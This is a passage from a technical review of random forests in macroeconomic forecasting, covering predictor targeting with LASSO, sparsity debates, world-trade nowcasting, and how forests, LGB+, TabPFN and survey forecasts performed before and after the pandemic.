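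Adding weak predictors lowers this bound because $\delta_n$ is a maximum, and with more candidates a large value is more likely to arise by chance. Suppose each weak predictor independently has a 0.1% chance of a spurious gain big enough to beat the strong ones. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 100 weak predictors and about 86% with 2,000. Borup and colleagues derive an approximation in which targeting raises the lower bound in proportion to the number of weak predictors it removes. That approximation assumes far fewer predictors than observations, so it doesn't apply to a dataset with 2,000 columns and 166 quarters.

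The problem gets worse further down the tree. If the true function is linear with coefficients $\beta_i$, and the node spans a width $w_i$ of predictor $i$, then

$$C^*=\frac{1}{16}\max_i \beta_i^2w_i^2,$$

where the maximum is over the strong predictors in the draw. Halving a node's width along a predictor cuts that predictor's possible gain to a quarter, and the smaller node also has fewer observations from which to estimate gains.

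As the sample grows without limit, $\delta_n$ goes to zero and $\rho_n$ rises to its upper bound. The argument gives weak predictors a true gain of zero by assuming they are unrelated to the strong ones, which is unrealistic for macroeconomic series. A weak predictor that moves closely with a strong one can be chosen for a split even in a very large sample, though such a split does much less harm than a split on noise.

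### Sample size, signal and shape

Borup and colleagues simulated the first split of a tree with one strong predictor and 1, 3, 7 or 15 weak ones, repeating each design 10,000 times. Every predictor was available for the split, so the probability of choosing the strong one could reach 1, and any failure came from noise. The tree found the strong predictor more often with more observations, fewer weak predictors or a stronger signal. They put the probability of splitting on a strong predictor at only about one half for a typical financial application, with 100 observations, a signal that accounts for at most 10% of the outcome's variance and about 5% of the predictors strong.

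The shape of the relationship also mattered a lot. The table shows the largest share of the true function's variance that a single split can explain.

| True relationship with the strong predictor | Largest true gain, $C^*$ |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.75 |
| Sine wave, two cycles | at most 0.38 |
| U-shape | 0.31 |
| Four-piece curve that changes direction | 0.26 |
| Sine wave, eight cycles | at most 0.08 |

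For the eight-cycle wave with eight predictors, the tree chose the strong one less than 20% of the time at every sample size and signal strength tested, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. It also chose the strong predictor much less often for the U-shape and the four-piece curve than for a straight line. Economists often use forests because they expect nonlinear relationships, but these can be the hardest for a tree's first split to detect.

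### Stronger trees that make similar mistakes

Splitting on a weak predictor wastes more than that one split. If a tree first divides the data by an irrelevant series, it has to make each useful split twice, once in each half. In one of the paper's examples, a six-leaf tree splits on the strong predictor three times but at only two distinct points.

A second theorem gives the loss for a linear function with one strong predictor, assuming unlimited data. A targeted tree with eight leaves leaves $1/8^2$, or 1.6%, of the function's variance unexplained. If an ordinary tree has a one-in-three chance of using the strong predictor at each split, the paper's formulas imply that it leaves at least 21% unexplained.

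These are results for single trees, and a forest can make up some of the loss by averaging. With many trees,

$$\text{forest MSE}=\bar\rho\times(\text{average tree RMSE})^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation between two trees' forecast errors. This is the trade-off behind Breiman's bound, but here the forecaster can measure both parts. Suppose the ordinary trees have an RMSE of 1 and a correlation of 0.80, so the forest's MSE is 0.80. Moderate targeting that changes these to 0.97 and 0.83 lowers the MSE to 0.78. Heavy targeting that changes them to 0.95 and 0.92 raises it to 0.83, even though each tree is now more accurate.

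To see this in real data, Borup and colleagues grew 500 trees for each number of predictors from 1 to 100, forecasting US employment one month ahead. As they kept more predictors, the trees' average error generally rose and the correlation between trees fell. Both changed fastest when they kept very few.

### The tests on US data

The macroeconomic application uses 100 series from FRED-MD for 1970–2018. The targets are growth in industrial production and employment, and the change in consumer price inflation, over 1, 3 and 12 months. The training sample initially ends in 1984 and then expands. LASSO keeps 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 predictors. Each tree has at most three levels of splits, and mtry is a third of the available predictors.

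The numbers below are the targeted forest's MSE divided by the ordinary forest's, not RMSEs relative to an AR model.

| Target and horizon | Keep 5 | Keep 10 | Keep 20 | Keep 30 | Keep 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Employment, 3 months | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Employment, 12 months | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Industrial production, 1 month | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
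| Industrial production, 3 months | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Inflation change, 1 month | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Inflation change, 3 months | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inflation change, 12 months | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The largest gains, both at twelve months, are 12% to 13%, or 6% to 7% in RMSE. The recommendation is to keep the best 10–30% of predictors. Averaged over the nine rows, the ratio is 0.985 with 5 predictors, 0.972 with 10, 0.969 with 20 or 30, and 0.975 with 50. The evidence against keeping only five is therefore fairly clear, but the choice between 10 and 50 matters little on average. In the version published in 2023, Borup and colleagues instead recommend 5–30% and report gains of up to 21%.

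Targeting did not improve one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production, whatever the number of predictors. Keeping only five raised their MSE by 32% in recessions. At twelve months, the gain from keeping five predictors came entirely from expansions, when the MSE fell by 25%, while in recessions it rose by 3%. For employment three months ahead, by contrast, keeping ten predictors lowered the MSE by 13% in recessions and by less than 1% in expansions. The twelve-month gains for inflation were tiny and not statistically significant.

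The other application forecasts the equity premium, the return on US shares above the risk-free rate, from 14 predictors over 1975–2017. Keeping five or ten predictors lowered the MSE by 5% to 6% at the twelve-month horizon. Keeping two raised it by 6% at twelve months and by 10% at three months.

Borup and colleagues attribute the better results at long horizons to weaker signals, which make it harder for a tree to find the strong predictors. Overlapping outcomes may also contribute, because a sample of 180 months contains only 15 separate years.

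This test is easier than the problem that motivates it, because even the first training sample has more months than predictors, and the dataset includes no lags. The trees have at most eight leaves, so the results may not apply to fully grown trees. A forecaster would also have had to choose the number of predictors without seeing the table.

### What a linear screen can miss

LASSO measures linear effects, so it may discard a predictor that a forest could use. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) makes the general point that penalised regressions miss nonlinear relationships unless the forecaster constructs nonlinear terms beforehand.

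LASSO can drop a useful predictor when its relationship with the outcome is U-shaped. If unemployment rises after both very high and very low inflation, its linear correlation with inflation may be zero, and LASSO would tend to drop inflation. A tree could still improve its fit by splitting off one arm of the U. LASSO and a tree's first split both miss pure interactions, such as an outcome that depends only on whether two series have the same sign. LASSO's omission does more harm, though, because a forest that still has both series might split on one by chance and then on the other, which would capture the interaction.

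Borup and colleagues responded by adding the square and cube of every predictor to the LASSO step. If LASSO selected any of the three terms, the forest received the original predictor. The best gains at twelve months hardly changed. One month ahead, the ratios for industrial production with 20 to 50 predictors fell from 1.01–1.02 to just below 1, and the 1.3% gain for employment with 30 predictors became statistically significant. But for inflation at twelve months, targeting with 10, 20 or 30 predictors now did slightly worse than no targeting. A further test with all squares and interactions, more than 5,000 terms in total, gave similar results.

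These tests suggest that the linear screen lowered the forest's accuracy only slightly in this dataset. The hybrid forests of Medeiros and colleagues also kept most of their accuracy when the adaptive LASSO selected their variables.

When several series contain similar information, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others, and adding squares and cubes does not solve this problem. The duplicates it drops would have made the forest less sensitive to mtry. If mtry is a third of the predictors, the remaining series is available at only a third of the splits, so a forecaster who discards many predictors may need a larger mtry.

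### Is the economy sparse?

Targeting assumes a sparse world, in which a few predictors matter and the rest do not. In a dense world, many predictors each matter a little, and discarding most of them loses information. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked which description fits six well-known datasets better. Their linear model treats each coefficient as

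$$\beta_i=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }1-q,\\ \text{a draw from }N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2)&\text{with probability }q,\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regression error. A small $q$ means a sparse model, and a small $\gamma^2$ means strong shrinkage of the coefficients that remain. The model estimates both from the data, starting from a prior that treats all values of $q$ as equally likely.

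Only one dataset, on US crime rates, was clearly sparse. For monthly growth in US industrial production, with 130 predictors and 659 months, the most likely value of $q$ was about 0.23, or roughly 30 predictors. But the data did not show which 30. No predictor was consistently excluded, and many different sets fitted about equally well. In forecasts from 1970 onwards, averaging over models of all sizes did better than averaging only over models with at most five or ten predictors, which in turn usually did better than using a single small model.

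Giannone and colleagues see uncertainty about which predictors to include as a reason why forests and other averaging methods succeed. This uncertainty also counts against choosing a single set of predictors before growing the forest. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that LASSO forecasts macroeconomic series about as well as ridge, but that its choice of predictors is unstable. This instability may do little harm if the candidates are close substitutes. Repeating the selection in each bootstrap sample would preserve some of the variety in the selected predictors, but would require more computation.

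The evidence for density depends partly on the prior. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reanalysed five of the six datasets, working from an earlier draft of the study. They found that many predictors that were likely to be included had coefficients close to zero. When they added two columns of random numbers to each dataset, the model for industrial production included these columns 12% and 21% of the time. Fava and Lopes consider this reasonable, but it is not far below the 23% typical of the real predictors. When they replaced the normal prior with one that allows more large coefficients, the model selected fewer predictors. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) likewise finds that the prior strongly affects how sparse a model of several macroeconomic series appears.

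In simulations by Giannone and colleagues, LASSO set most of the coefficients to zero even when all 100 predictors had an effect, because each effect was small. The number of predictors that LASSO keeps is therefore poor evidence of how many matter.

Whether the model is sparse also depends on how the predictors are represented. If the target responds only to the first common factor, the model is sparse in factors but dense in the original series, since the factor combines them all. Likewise, a model can be sparse in moving average factors but dense in the lags they combine. Compressing the data first can therefore make selecting predictors with LASSO more plausible.

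Recent work on selection, mostly with linear models, has not produced a general winner:

- *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) starts from common factors, which imply many small coefficients, and reports good results for a dense method.
- *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) finds a sparse signal when it estimates current wage growth using indicators from the text of interviews with firms.
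- *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) covers six regional markets. A method based on repeated significance tests was as accurate as LASSO with less than a tenth as many variables.
- *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares sparse and dense asset-pricing models that both fit the training data exactly. The sparse model pulls ahead only when the set of candidates is very large.

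The electricity result suggests that LASSO can keep many more variables than a forecast needs. A forest might still benefit from some of the extra ones, because they make its trees less alike.

### Why not let the forest choose?

A forest already selects variables, so a forecaster could give it both the raw series and the factors without choosing between them first. Goulet Coulombe did this with 1,041 overlapping columns, and the approach worked well for unemployment. Overlap is less harmful than Theorem 1 might suggest, because a near-copy of a useful column is also useful.

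But the forest does not always select predictors well. In the comparison of sixteen feature sets, adding the raw series to common factors eliminated the forest's advantage in direct twelve-month forecasts of consumer prices. The factors were still available, but they were now among many more candidate predictors.

The rule against using later data also applies to selecting predictors. With 200 quarters of data and 2,000 predictors that are pure noise, the predictor most closely related to the target will typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with it by chance. If the forecaster selects that predictor using all 200 quarters, the chance correlation extends into the test period and looks like forecasting ability. Chinn, Meunier and Stumpner (2023), in *Nowcasting World Trade with Machine Learning*, note that earlier studies have generally selected predictors once, on the full sample.

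### Selection and compression together: world trade

Chinn and colleagues estimate annual growth in the volume of world trade before the official figures appear, about eight weeks after the end of each month. They have 599 candidate series, including shipping costs, port traffic and business surveys, and at most 271 months of data. Their test runs from January 2012 to April 2022 and covers four target months: the two before the current one, the current month and the next. They use three steps, which they repeat at every date:

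1. Select 60 series with least angle regression, a close relative of LASSO. It starts with the series most correlated with the target and increases its coefficient until another series is equally correlated with the remaining error. It then adjusts both coefficients together until a third series catches up, and so on.
2. Compute a few common factors from the selected series.
3. Forecast trade from these factors with the Macroeconomic Random Forest, which has a regression in each leaf.

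Ordinary common factors ignore the target, but here the target determines which series enter them.

Selection lowered RMSE by 10–15% on average and by up to 40%. Using factors instead of feeding the 60 series directly into the model lowered it by another 10–15%. Replacing least squares with the Macroeconomic Random Forest lowered it by a further 15–20%. Overall, the full method's RMSE was on average 26% lower than that of least squares on factors from all the series. The method also beat an elastic net, which selects and forecasts in one step, and a dynamic factor model that used the same selected series.

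Selection and factors both improved the ordinary random forest, but it still did worse than least squares. The difference was significant at the 10% level for the earliest of the four target months. Better inputs were not enough to make up for the forest's use of leaf averages in such a short sample. The Macroeconomic Random Forest beat least squares in both 2012–2019 and 2020–2022, but by less in the earlier, calmer years.

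Least angle regression, which takes account of the series already chosen, did better than ranking series by their individual relation to world trade. It selected some that an economist might have overlooked, such as Japanese steel production and Danish car registrations. These may not be closely correlated with world trade on their own, but they can add information that the other predictors lack.

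The gains from selection are probably somewhat overstated. Chinn and colleagues reselected the series at each date, but they chose the selection method and the number of series (60) by comparing forecast errors over the same 2012–2022 test period. They also tuned the forests on the last 12 months of each training sample, after using those months to select the series. This makes the tuning less reliable but doesn't leak information from the test period. They used data as revised by July 2022, though trade statistics usually change little after publication.

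## Forecasts during and after the pandemic

In 2020, random forests did well at forecasting UK series that moved only moderately, such as unemployment, but badly at forecasting hours worked, which fluctuated more than ever before. Later US results were worse. A forest that had been more accurate than the AR model for unemployment and inflation before the pandemic was less accurate at every horizon afterwards.

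### The United Kingdom, 2008–2020

For *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanovic built a dataset of 112 monthly UK series and added 19 US ones. The data start in January 1998, so the first training sample has about 120 months, fewer than the 131 series even before lags are added. The test runs from January 2008 to the autumn of 2020 and covers twelve targets, with forecasts of average growth over one, two and three months. Every model is re-estimated monthly. The forest has 500 trees and considers a third of the predictors at each split. These predictors include common factors and lags, and one version adds the MARX moving averages.

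The paper reports mean squared errors relative to an AR model. The table gives their square roots (relative RMSEs), first for the forest without MARX and then for the forest with it.

| Target | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
| Employment | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
| Consumer credit | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.87 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
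| Consumer prices | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 1.02 → 1.00 |
| Hours worked | 1.15 → 1.10 | 1.00 → 1.02 | 1.01 → 1.03 |
| Industrial production | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.14 → 1.27 | 1.09 → 1.09 |
| Manufacturers' prices | 1.09 → 1.05 | 1.15 → 1.12 | 1.19 → 1.18 |

The forest did best for the labour market and credit. MARX improved forecasts of employment and unemployment, as it had in the US data, but not of industrial production, where the US gains had been large. Five of the six gains for employment and unemployment with MARX are statistically significant.

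Much of the forest's gain over the AR before the pandemic came from the turbulent years 2008–2010. With MARX, the forest's RMSE for unemployment was 10% to 14% below the AR's in 2008–2019, but only 3% to 4% below it in 2011–2019.

### Forests that can extrapolate, and forests that cannot

A standard random forest cannot predict values outside the range of past outcomes, and the pandemic was a natural test of this limit. Forests that fit a regression in each leaf can predict beyond that range. The table shows relative RMSE one month ahead for 2020 alone, which is at most eleven months of data.

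| Target | Forest | Forest with MARX | Autoregressive leaves | Factor leaves | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing costs in the retail price index | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 10.28 | 7.67 |
| Retail prices | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.69 |
| Consumer prices | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Consumer credit | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Manufacturers' prices | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.73 |

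The data start in 1998, so the only recession in the training sample was that of 2008–2009, when output and housing costs collapsed together. Most models that used the large dataset therefore predicted another collapse in housing costs, which did not happen. The forest made the same mistake, but because it could only average past outcomes, its error was far smaller than that of ridge or the forest with factor leaves. Forests with autoregressive leaves did well because they relied on past values of housing costs.

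For manufacturers' prices, the gain from MARX has a plausible economic explanation. The ordinary forest relied on the latest oil prices, while the forest with MARX relied most on their average change over six months. The forest with MARX predicted most of the fall in manufacturers' prices in the spring of 2020 without predicting another large fall in the autumn.

The forecasts of hours worked give the strongest evidence that extrapolation helps. One month ahead, the four forests with linear leaves had relative RMSEs of 0.83 to 0.88, against 1.17 for the ordinary forest. The ability to extrapolate was not enough by itself, since a neural network and kernel ridge regression can also extrapolate but scored 1.02 and 1.22. The advantage disappeared three months ahead, where the forests with linear leaves scored between 1.19 and 2.17 and the ordinary forest scored 1.01.

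These numbers for hours cover 2011–2020. In the working paper, the table labelled as covering only 2020 repeats the 2011–2020 results for six of the twelve targets, including all three labour market series. For hours this probably matters little, because the swings of 2020 dominate the squared errors. For unemployment three months ahead, the forest with MARX had a relative RMSE of 0.97 in 2011–2019 and 0.92 in 2011–2020 in the other tables. Adding 2020 could lower the ratio only if the ratio for 2020 alone was below 0.92, so the forest beat the AR for unemployment during the pandemic.

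The paper attributes the mild response of unemployment to government intervention. Linear models with many predictors predicted a collapse in employment, and a forecast of no change beat all of them. The paper concludes that nonlinear methods able to extrapolate had an advantage in 2020. That holds for hours one month ahead, but for most of the price and credit series in the table, the ordinary forest with MARX did at least as well as those methods.

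### The United States before and after 2020

In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe tests a forest on quarterly US data in two periods. The predictors are four lags of each FRED-QD series, moving averages over two, four and eight quarters, and four common factors with four lags each. If every series is used, there are more than 1,700 predictors and at most about 250 quarters of data. The forest has 500 trees, each grown on 75% of the observations.

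The first test period runs from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4. The second runs from 2021Q1 to 2025Q1 for inflation, housing starts and the change in the term spread. For GDP, unemployment and industrial production, it starts in 2022Q1 because the rebound from the pandemic distorts comparisons in 2021. The table shows the forest's RMSE relative to a four-lag AR, first for the earlier period and then for the later one.

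| Target | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 → 1.43 | 0.95 → 1.89 | 0.90 → 1.45 |
| Inflation | 0.96 → 1.18 | 0.83 → 1.16 | 0.90 → 1.22 |
| GDP | 0.93 → 1.06 | 0.93 → 1.21 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 → 1.06 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 1.12 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 → 0.91 | 1.03 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.13 |
| Change in term spread | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 1.19 |

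The forest beat the AR in 12 of the 18 cases before the pandemic and in five afterwards. The average ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.14. Forecasts of unemployment and inflation, for which forests had looked most useful, worsened at every horizon.

Naghi and colleagues had already found forests disappointing for monthly inflation in 2020–2022, so the inflation result is not unique to this experiment. According to the paper's text, the forest failed catastrophically for both unemployment and industrial production, but the table supports this only for unemployment. The model that failed badly for industrial production was ordinary boosted trees, with a ratio of 2.00 at two quarters.

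Nearly every method did well at forecasting GDP four quarters ahead. The forest's RMSE was 35% below the AR benchmark's, and ridge's was 34% below. The forest's mean absolute error was only 6% below the AR's, so most of its gain in RMSE came from avoiding a few very large errors that the AR made.

### Letting trees and straight lines compete

*LGB+* is named for its method, which addresses a weakness of all tree methods: they approximate straight lines inefficiently, with steps. A single slope can capture some almost mechanical relationships in the data, such as new claims for unemployment benefits preceding measured unemployment and building permits preceding housing starts.

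Ordinary boosting corrects its errors only with small trees, and LGB+ adds a second kind of correction. Starting from the average outcome, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the quarters and compute the current forecast errors on it.
2. Fit a shallow tree to those errors.
3. From a random subset of the predictors, pick the one most correlated with the errors and fit a straight line to them.
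4. Test both corrections on the quarters outside the subsample, and apply only the better one, scaled down by a learning rate $\eta$.

The update is $F_t=F_{t-1}+\eta\,u_t$, where $u_t$ is the correction, from either the tree or the line, with the smaller error on the held-out quarters. Suppose the current forecast is 2.0 and $\eta=0.1$. The tree's correction is 0.5, with an error of 1.00, and the line's is 0.8, with an error of 0.97. The line's error is smaller, so the forecast becomes $2.0+0.1\times0.8=2.08$. Many such small linear steps approximate LASSO, so the method also selects predictors without a separate penalty.

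With only about 250 quarters, the held-out set is small, so chance can decide the winner. A simpler variant therefore alternates between blocks of trees and single linear steps on a fixed schedule. In simulations with six predictors, both variants did well in linear and nonlinear designs, but their gains over a forest were often small. For a linear design with 250 observations and twice as much noise as signal, the out-of-sample $R^2$ was 0.27 for LGB+ and 0.25 for the forest. The simulations also used too few predictors to show how well the method works when predictors outnumber observations.

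### How the rivals compared

Goulet Coulombe also compares the forest with three very different alternatives. Kernel ridge weights past quarters by their similarity to the present. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and the comparison uses its median forecast. TabPFN is a foundation model, meaning a large neural network trained in advance for use on many problems. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables, and it takes the economic data as input and returns forecasts in a single pass, without further training.

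The next table averages relative RMSE over the three horizons, again before and after the pandemic.

| Target | Forest | LGB+ | TabPFN | Kernel ridge | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.90 → 1.59 | 0.75 → 1.55 | 0.81 → 1.05 | 1.30 → 2.56 | 0.97 → 0.85 |
| Inflation | 0.90 → 1.19 | 0.91 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 1.03 | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 1.29 |
| GDP | 0.95 → 0.97 | 1.02 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 1.09 |
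| Industrial production | 1.00 → 1.04 | 1.04 → 0.96 | 1.05 → 1.51 | 1.01 → 1.05 | 1.09 → 0.78 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 → 1.00 | 1.02 → 1.12 | 1.01 → 1.06 | 1.02 → 0.97 | 1.03 → 0.99 |
| Change in term spread | 0.95 → 1.06 | 1.11 → 0.88 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.94 | not available |

LGB+ had its best result for unemployment before the pandemic. One quarter ahead, its ratio was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the forest. The two were much closer in mean absolute error, at 0.70 and 0.74, so most of LGB+'s lead came from reducing a few large errors. Adding straight lines helped little afterwards, when LGB+ did almost as badly as the forest for unemployment.

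Goulet Coulombe calls kernel ridge the strongest machine learning method after the pandemic, particularly for inflation. It beat the AR for inflation at all three horizons, with ratios of 0.94, 0.70 and 0.76. For unemployment, its ratios were 3.11, 2.56 and 2.00, and its one-quarter forecast was the worst of any method. TabPFN was the best method for GDP four quarters ahead and the only one to beat the AR for unemployment one quarter ahead, but it was far worse than the forest for industrial production.

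The survey held up well for unemployment and industrial production. The paper describes it as remaining solid for everything except inflation, but the survey's GDP forecasts one and two quarters ahead had ratios of 1.20 and 1.31, worse than the forest's. The professional forecasters also did poorly on inflation during the surge, with a ratio of 1.59 one quarter ahead.

### What the benchmark can explain

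A relative RMSE can rise because the forest got worse or because the AR got better. Goulet Coulombe remarks that the AR collapsed for unemployment and industrial production, and that other models therefore benefited from a "small denominator". This is backwards, because the AR's error is the denominator, so a collapse makes the denominator larger and lowers the ratio. A bad benchmark can help explain the 0.65 for GDP, but not the forest's 1.43 for unemployment.

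For unemployment one quarter ahead, the ratio of the forest's RMSE to the AR's rose from 0.86 to 1.43 between the two periods. The tables give only ratios, so they do not show how the forest's own RMSE changed. It would have risen by about 66% if the AR's RMSE had stayed the same, more than tripled if the AR's had doubled, and fallen by about 17% if the AR's had halved.

In official figures, unemployment stayed between about 3.5% and 4.2% from 2022 to early 2025. One quarter ahead, only TabPFN beat the AR, and even the survey did not, which suggests that the AR was still a strong benchmark. Four quarters ahead, the AR did badly, with an RMSE twice the survey's. The forest's RMSE was 45% larger than the AR's, or about three times the survey's, so the forest did worse at that horizon than its ratio to the AR suggests.

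For inflation, the AR benchmark's unusual accuracy after 2021 probably explains part of the reversal. As Goulet Coulombe points out in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), the AR's training data include the 1970s, so it forecast that high inflation would persist. This can't be the whole explanation, because kernel ridge still beat the AR.

### A recession that did not come

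The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and signals like those that followed had usually preceded a recession in earlier decades. *LGB+* measures each series' importance by shuffling its values. If shuffling improves the forecasts, the series had been making them worse. By this measure, the production of nondurable materials and spending on services worsened the linear part of the forecasts for industrial production. According to Goulet Coulombe, these series pointed to a recession. Ordinary boosted trees likewise predicted a jump in unemployment that did not happen.

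Goulet Coulombe did not apply this analysis to the forest, but the forest used the same columns. The forest will predict rising unemployment if the most similar past quarters, with fast-rising interest rates and cautious banks, mostly preceded recessions.

Housing starts provide a useful check, because higher interest rates did slow housing. For this series, the forest improved on the AR one and two quarters ahead in the period after the pandemic, but not before it. The alternating variant of LGB+ did better still one quarter ahead, with a ratio of 0.83. Its forecast for 2022Q3 gave large weights to the preceding months of rising rates and to 1981, another period of very high rates. It gave almost no weight to the crisis of 2007–2008, which had other causes, and negative weights to quarters around 1983, when falling rates revived housing. A forest's weights are never negative, so it cannot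 use opposite cases in this way.

False signals are therefore a good explanation for part of the failure, but they do not explain why the forest did so much worse than ridge, which used the same predictors. Ridge's ratios for unemployment were 1.14, 1.02 and 0.59, against 1.43, 1.89 and 1.45 for the forest. For GDP one and two quarters ahead, ridge beat the AR and the forest did not. Perhaps ridge's heavy shrinkage kept its forecasts close to the average, which worked well when nothing dramatic happened.

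Relationships between variables also seem to have changed in ways unrelated to recessions. Building permits were by far the most important predictor of housing starts before 2020, but afterwards they made the forecasts worse. Past values of industrial production helped steadily before the pandemic, but afterwards they helped in some quarters and hurt in others. If the old relationship no longer holds, more training data from before the pandemic does not help, and the forecaster has to wait for new data, which arrive at four rows a year.

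### How much 13 to 17 quarters can show

The same shortage limits what anyone can conclude from the later period, which has 13 quarters for some targets and 17 for others. Those quarters contain little more than one inflation surge and one rise in interest rates. Forecasts four quarters ahead also overlap heavily, since 13 quarters contain only three separate years.

The Diebold-Mariano statistics make the uncertainty visible. Positive values favour the forest, and those beyond about ±2 are significant.

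| Target | Period | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Before | 2.53 | 0.89 | 2.83 |
| Unemployment | After | −1.05 | −1.15 | −0.97 |
| Inflation | Before | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Inflation | After | −1.02 | −1.04 | −2.84 |

With so few quarters, even an RMSE 89% above the AR's is not a statistically significant difference. Only the result for inflation four quarters ahead is significant, and the test is unreliable in samples this small. The failures at different horizons are not independent evidence, because they come from the same few years. However, the forest's mean absolute errors for unemployment were also 32% to 63% above the AR's, so its poor record is not due to a single very bad quarter.

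Goulet Coulombe's risk-return study asks a related question: how badly does a model fail when it fails? It treats the AR's squared error minus the model's as a return $r_t$, positive when the model does better. The Sortino ratio, a measure from finance, divides the average return by the typical size of the losses:

$$\text{Sortino}=\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t}\min(r_t,0)^2}} .$$

Returns of 3, 3, −1 and −1 average 1 and give a Sortino ratio of 1.41. Returns of 7, 3, −3 and −3 also average 1 but give a ratio of 0.47.

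For unemployment four quarters ahead in 2007–2019, the forest and a neural network had similar average returns, with mean squared errors 20% and 18% below the AR's. The forest looked by far the safer choice, with a Sortino ratio of 4.8 against the neural network's 0.5. After the pandemic, the forest's ratio fell to −0.63, while the neural network's rose to 0.63. Risk scores measure how a model coped with the past, and the 2007–2019 period contained nothing like 2022. Goulet Coulombe calls the post-pandemic scores only suggestive, and this reversal is a reason to treat the earlier ones with similar care.

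### Comparing models with forecasters in real time

The survey is the hardest benchmark to compare fairly, because its panel and the models have different information. Some differences favour the panel, which can use judgement, private models and news that no dataset contains. The survey also takes place around the middle of a quarter, when some monthly figures for that quarter are already out.

Publication delays are another difference. A quarterly dataset lists GDP and productivity next to interest rates for the same date, although interest rates are known at once and productivity only much later. *LGB+* shifts 37 slowly published series by one quarter so that the models do not use figures before their release. The shift may be too strict for some series, such as GDP, whose first estimate appears about a month after the quarter ends, in time for the survey.

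The shift does not correct for data revisions, which favour the models. The first official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed US GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%, but later revisions put the decline at more than 8%. Forecasters at the start of 2009 had only the smaller figure, while a model trained on today's data uses the larger one. Scoring forecasts against revised figures also penalises a panel that correctly predicted the first estimate.

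Revisions matter most for GDP and other national accounts, and much less for unemployment and consumer prices. They should therefore have little effect on the comparison for inflation before the pandemic, where the survey beat the forest with an average ratio of 0.81 against 0.90. For GDP, the survey's average ratio of 0.92 probably understates its skill. Its GDP forecasts one quarter ahead had a Sortino ratio of 1.80, against 0.50 for the forest, so the survey rarely did much worse than the AR.

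Goulet Coulombe's Edge Ratio compares how far a model beats all the others when it is the most accurate with how far it falls behind when it is not. A model with no special advantage would score 1. For GDP before the pandemic, the survey scored 0.08 one quarter ahead and 1.10 four quarters ahead. Its panel may therefore have had more information that the models lacked at the longer horizon, where a few extra monthly figures should matter least.

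Past versions of FRED-QD cover the whole later period, so a real-time test of that period is feasible. It would show whether forests did as badly with the data forecasters had at the time.

### Foundation models and knowledge of the future

If a foundation model was trained on economic series up to 2024, the accuracy of its forecasts for 2022 may partly reflect the 2022 data in its training set. TabPFN largely avoids this risk because it was trained on artificial tables, but nobody knows yet how well patterns from those tables carry over to economies that change.

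Other foundation models are built for time series. Jetwiriyanon and Susnjak (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, applied several to economic indicators without further training. The models matched or beat classical ones in calm and volatile conditions. They lost accuracy during sudden shocks but recovered it faster than the classical models did. Quick recovery would be valuable after a break like the pandemic, when a forest still averages over decades of old data.

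*MACROCAST* (2026) addresses both data revisions and knowledge of the future. At each forecast date, its developers fit econometric models to the data as published by then, and retrain the foundation model on artificial series generated from those models. The comparison includes an AR model, a factor model and two general-purpose foundation models, Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small, both used as released. Moirai2-Small was trained on 27 billion observations from nine fields, so it would be hard to check that none of them reveals the outcomes of a test period.
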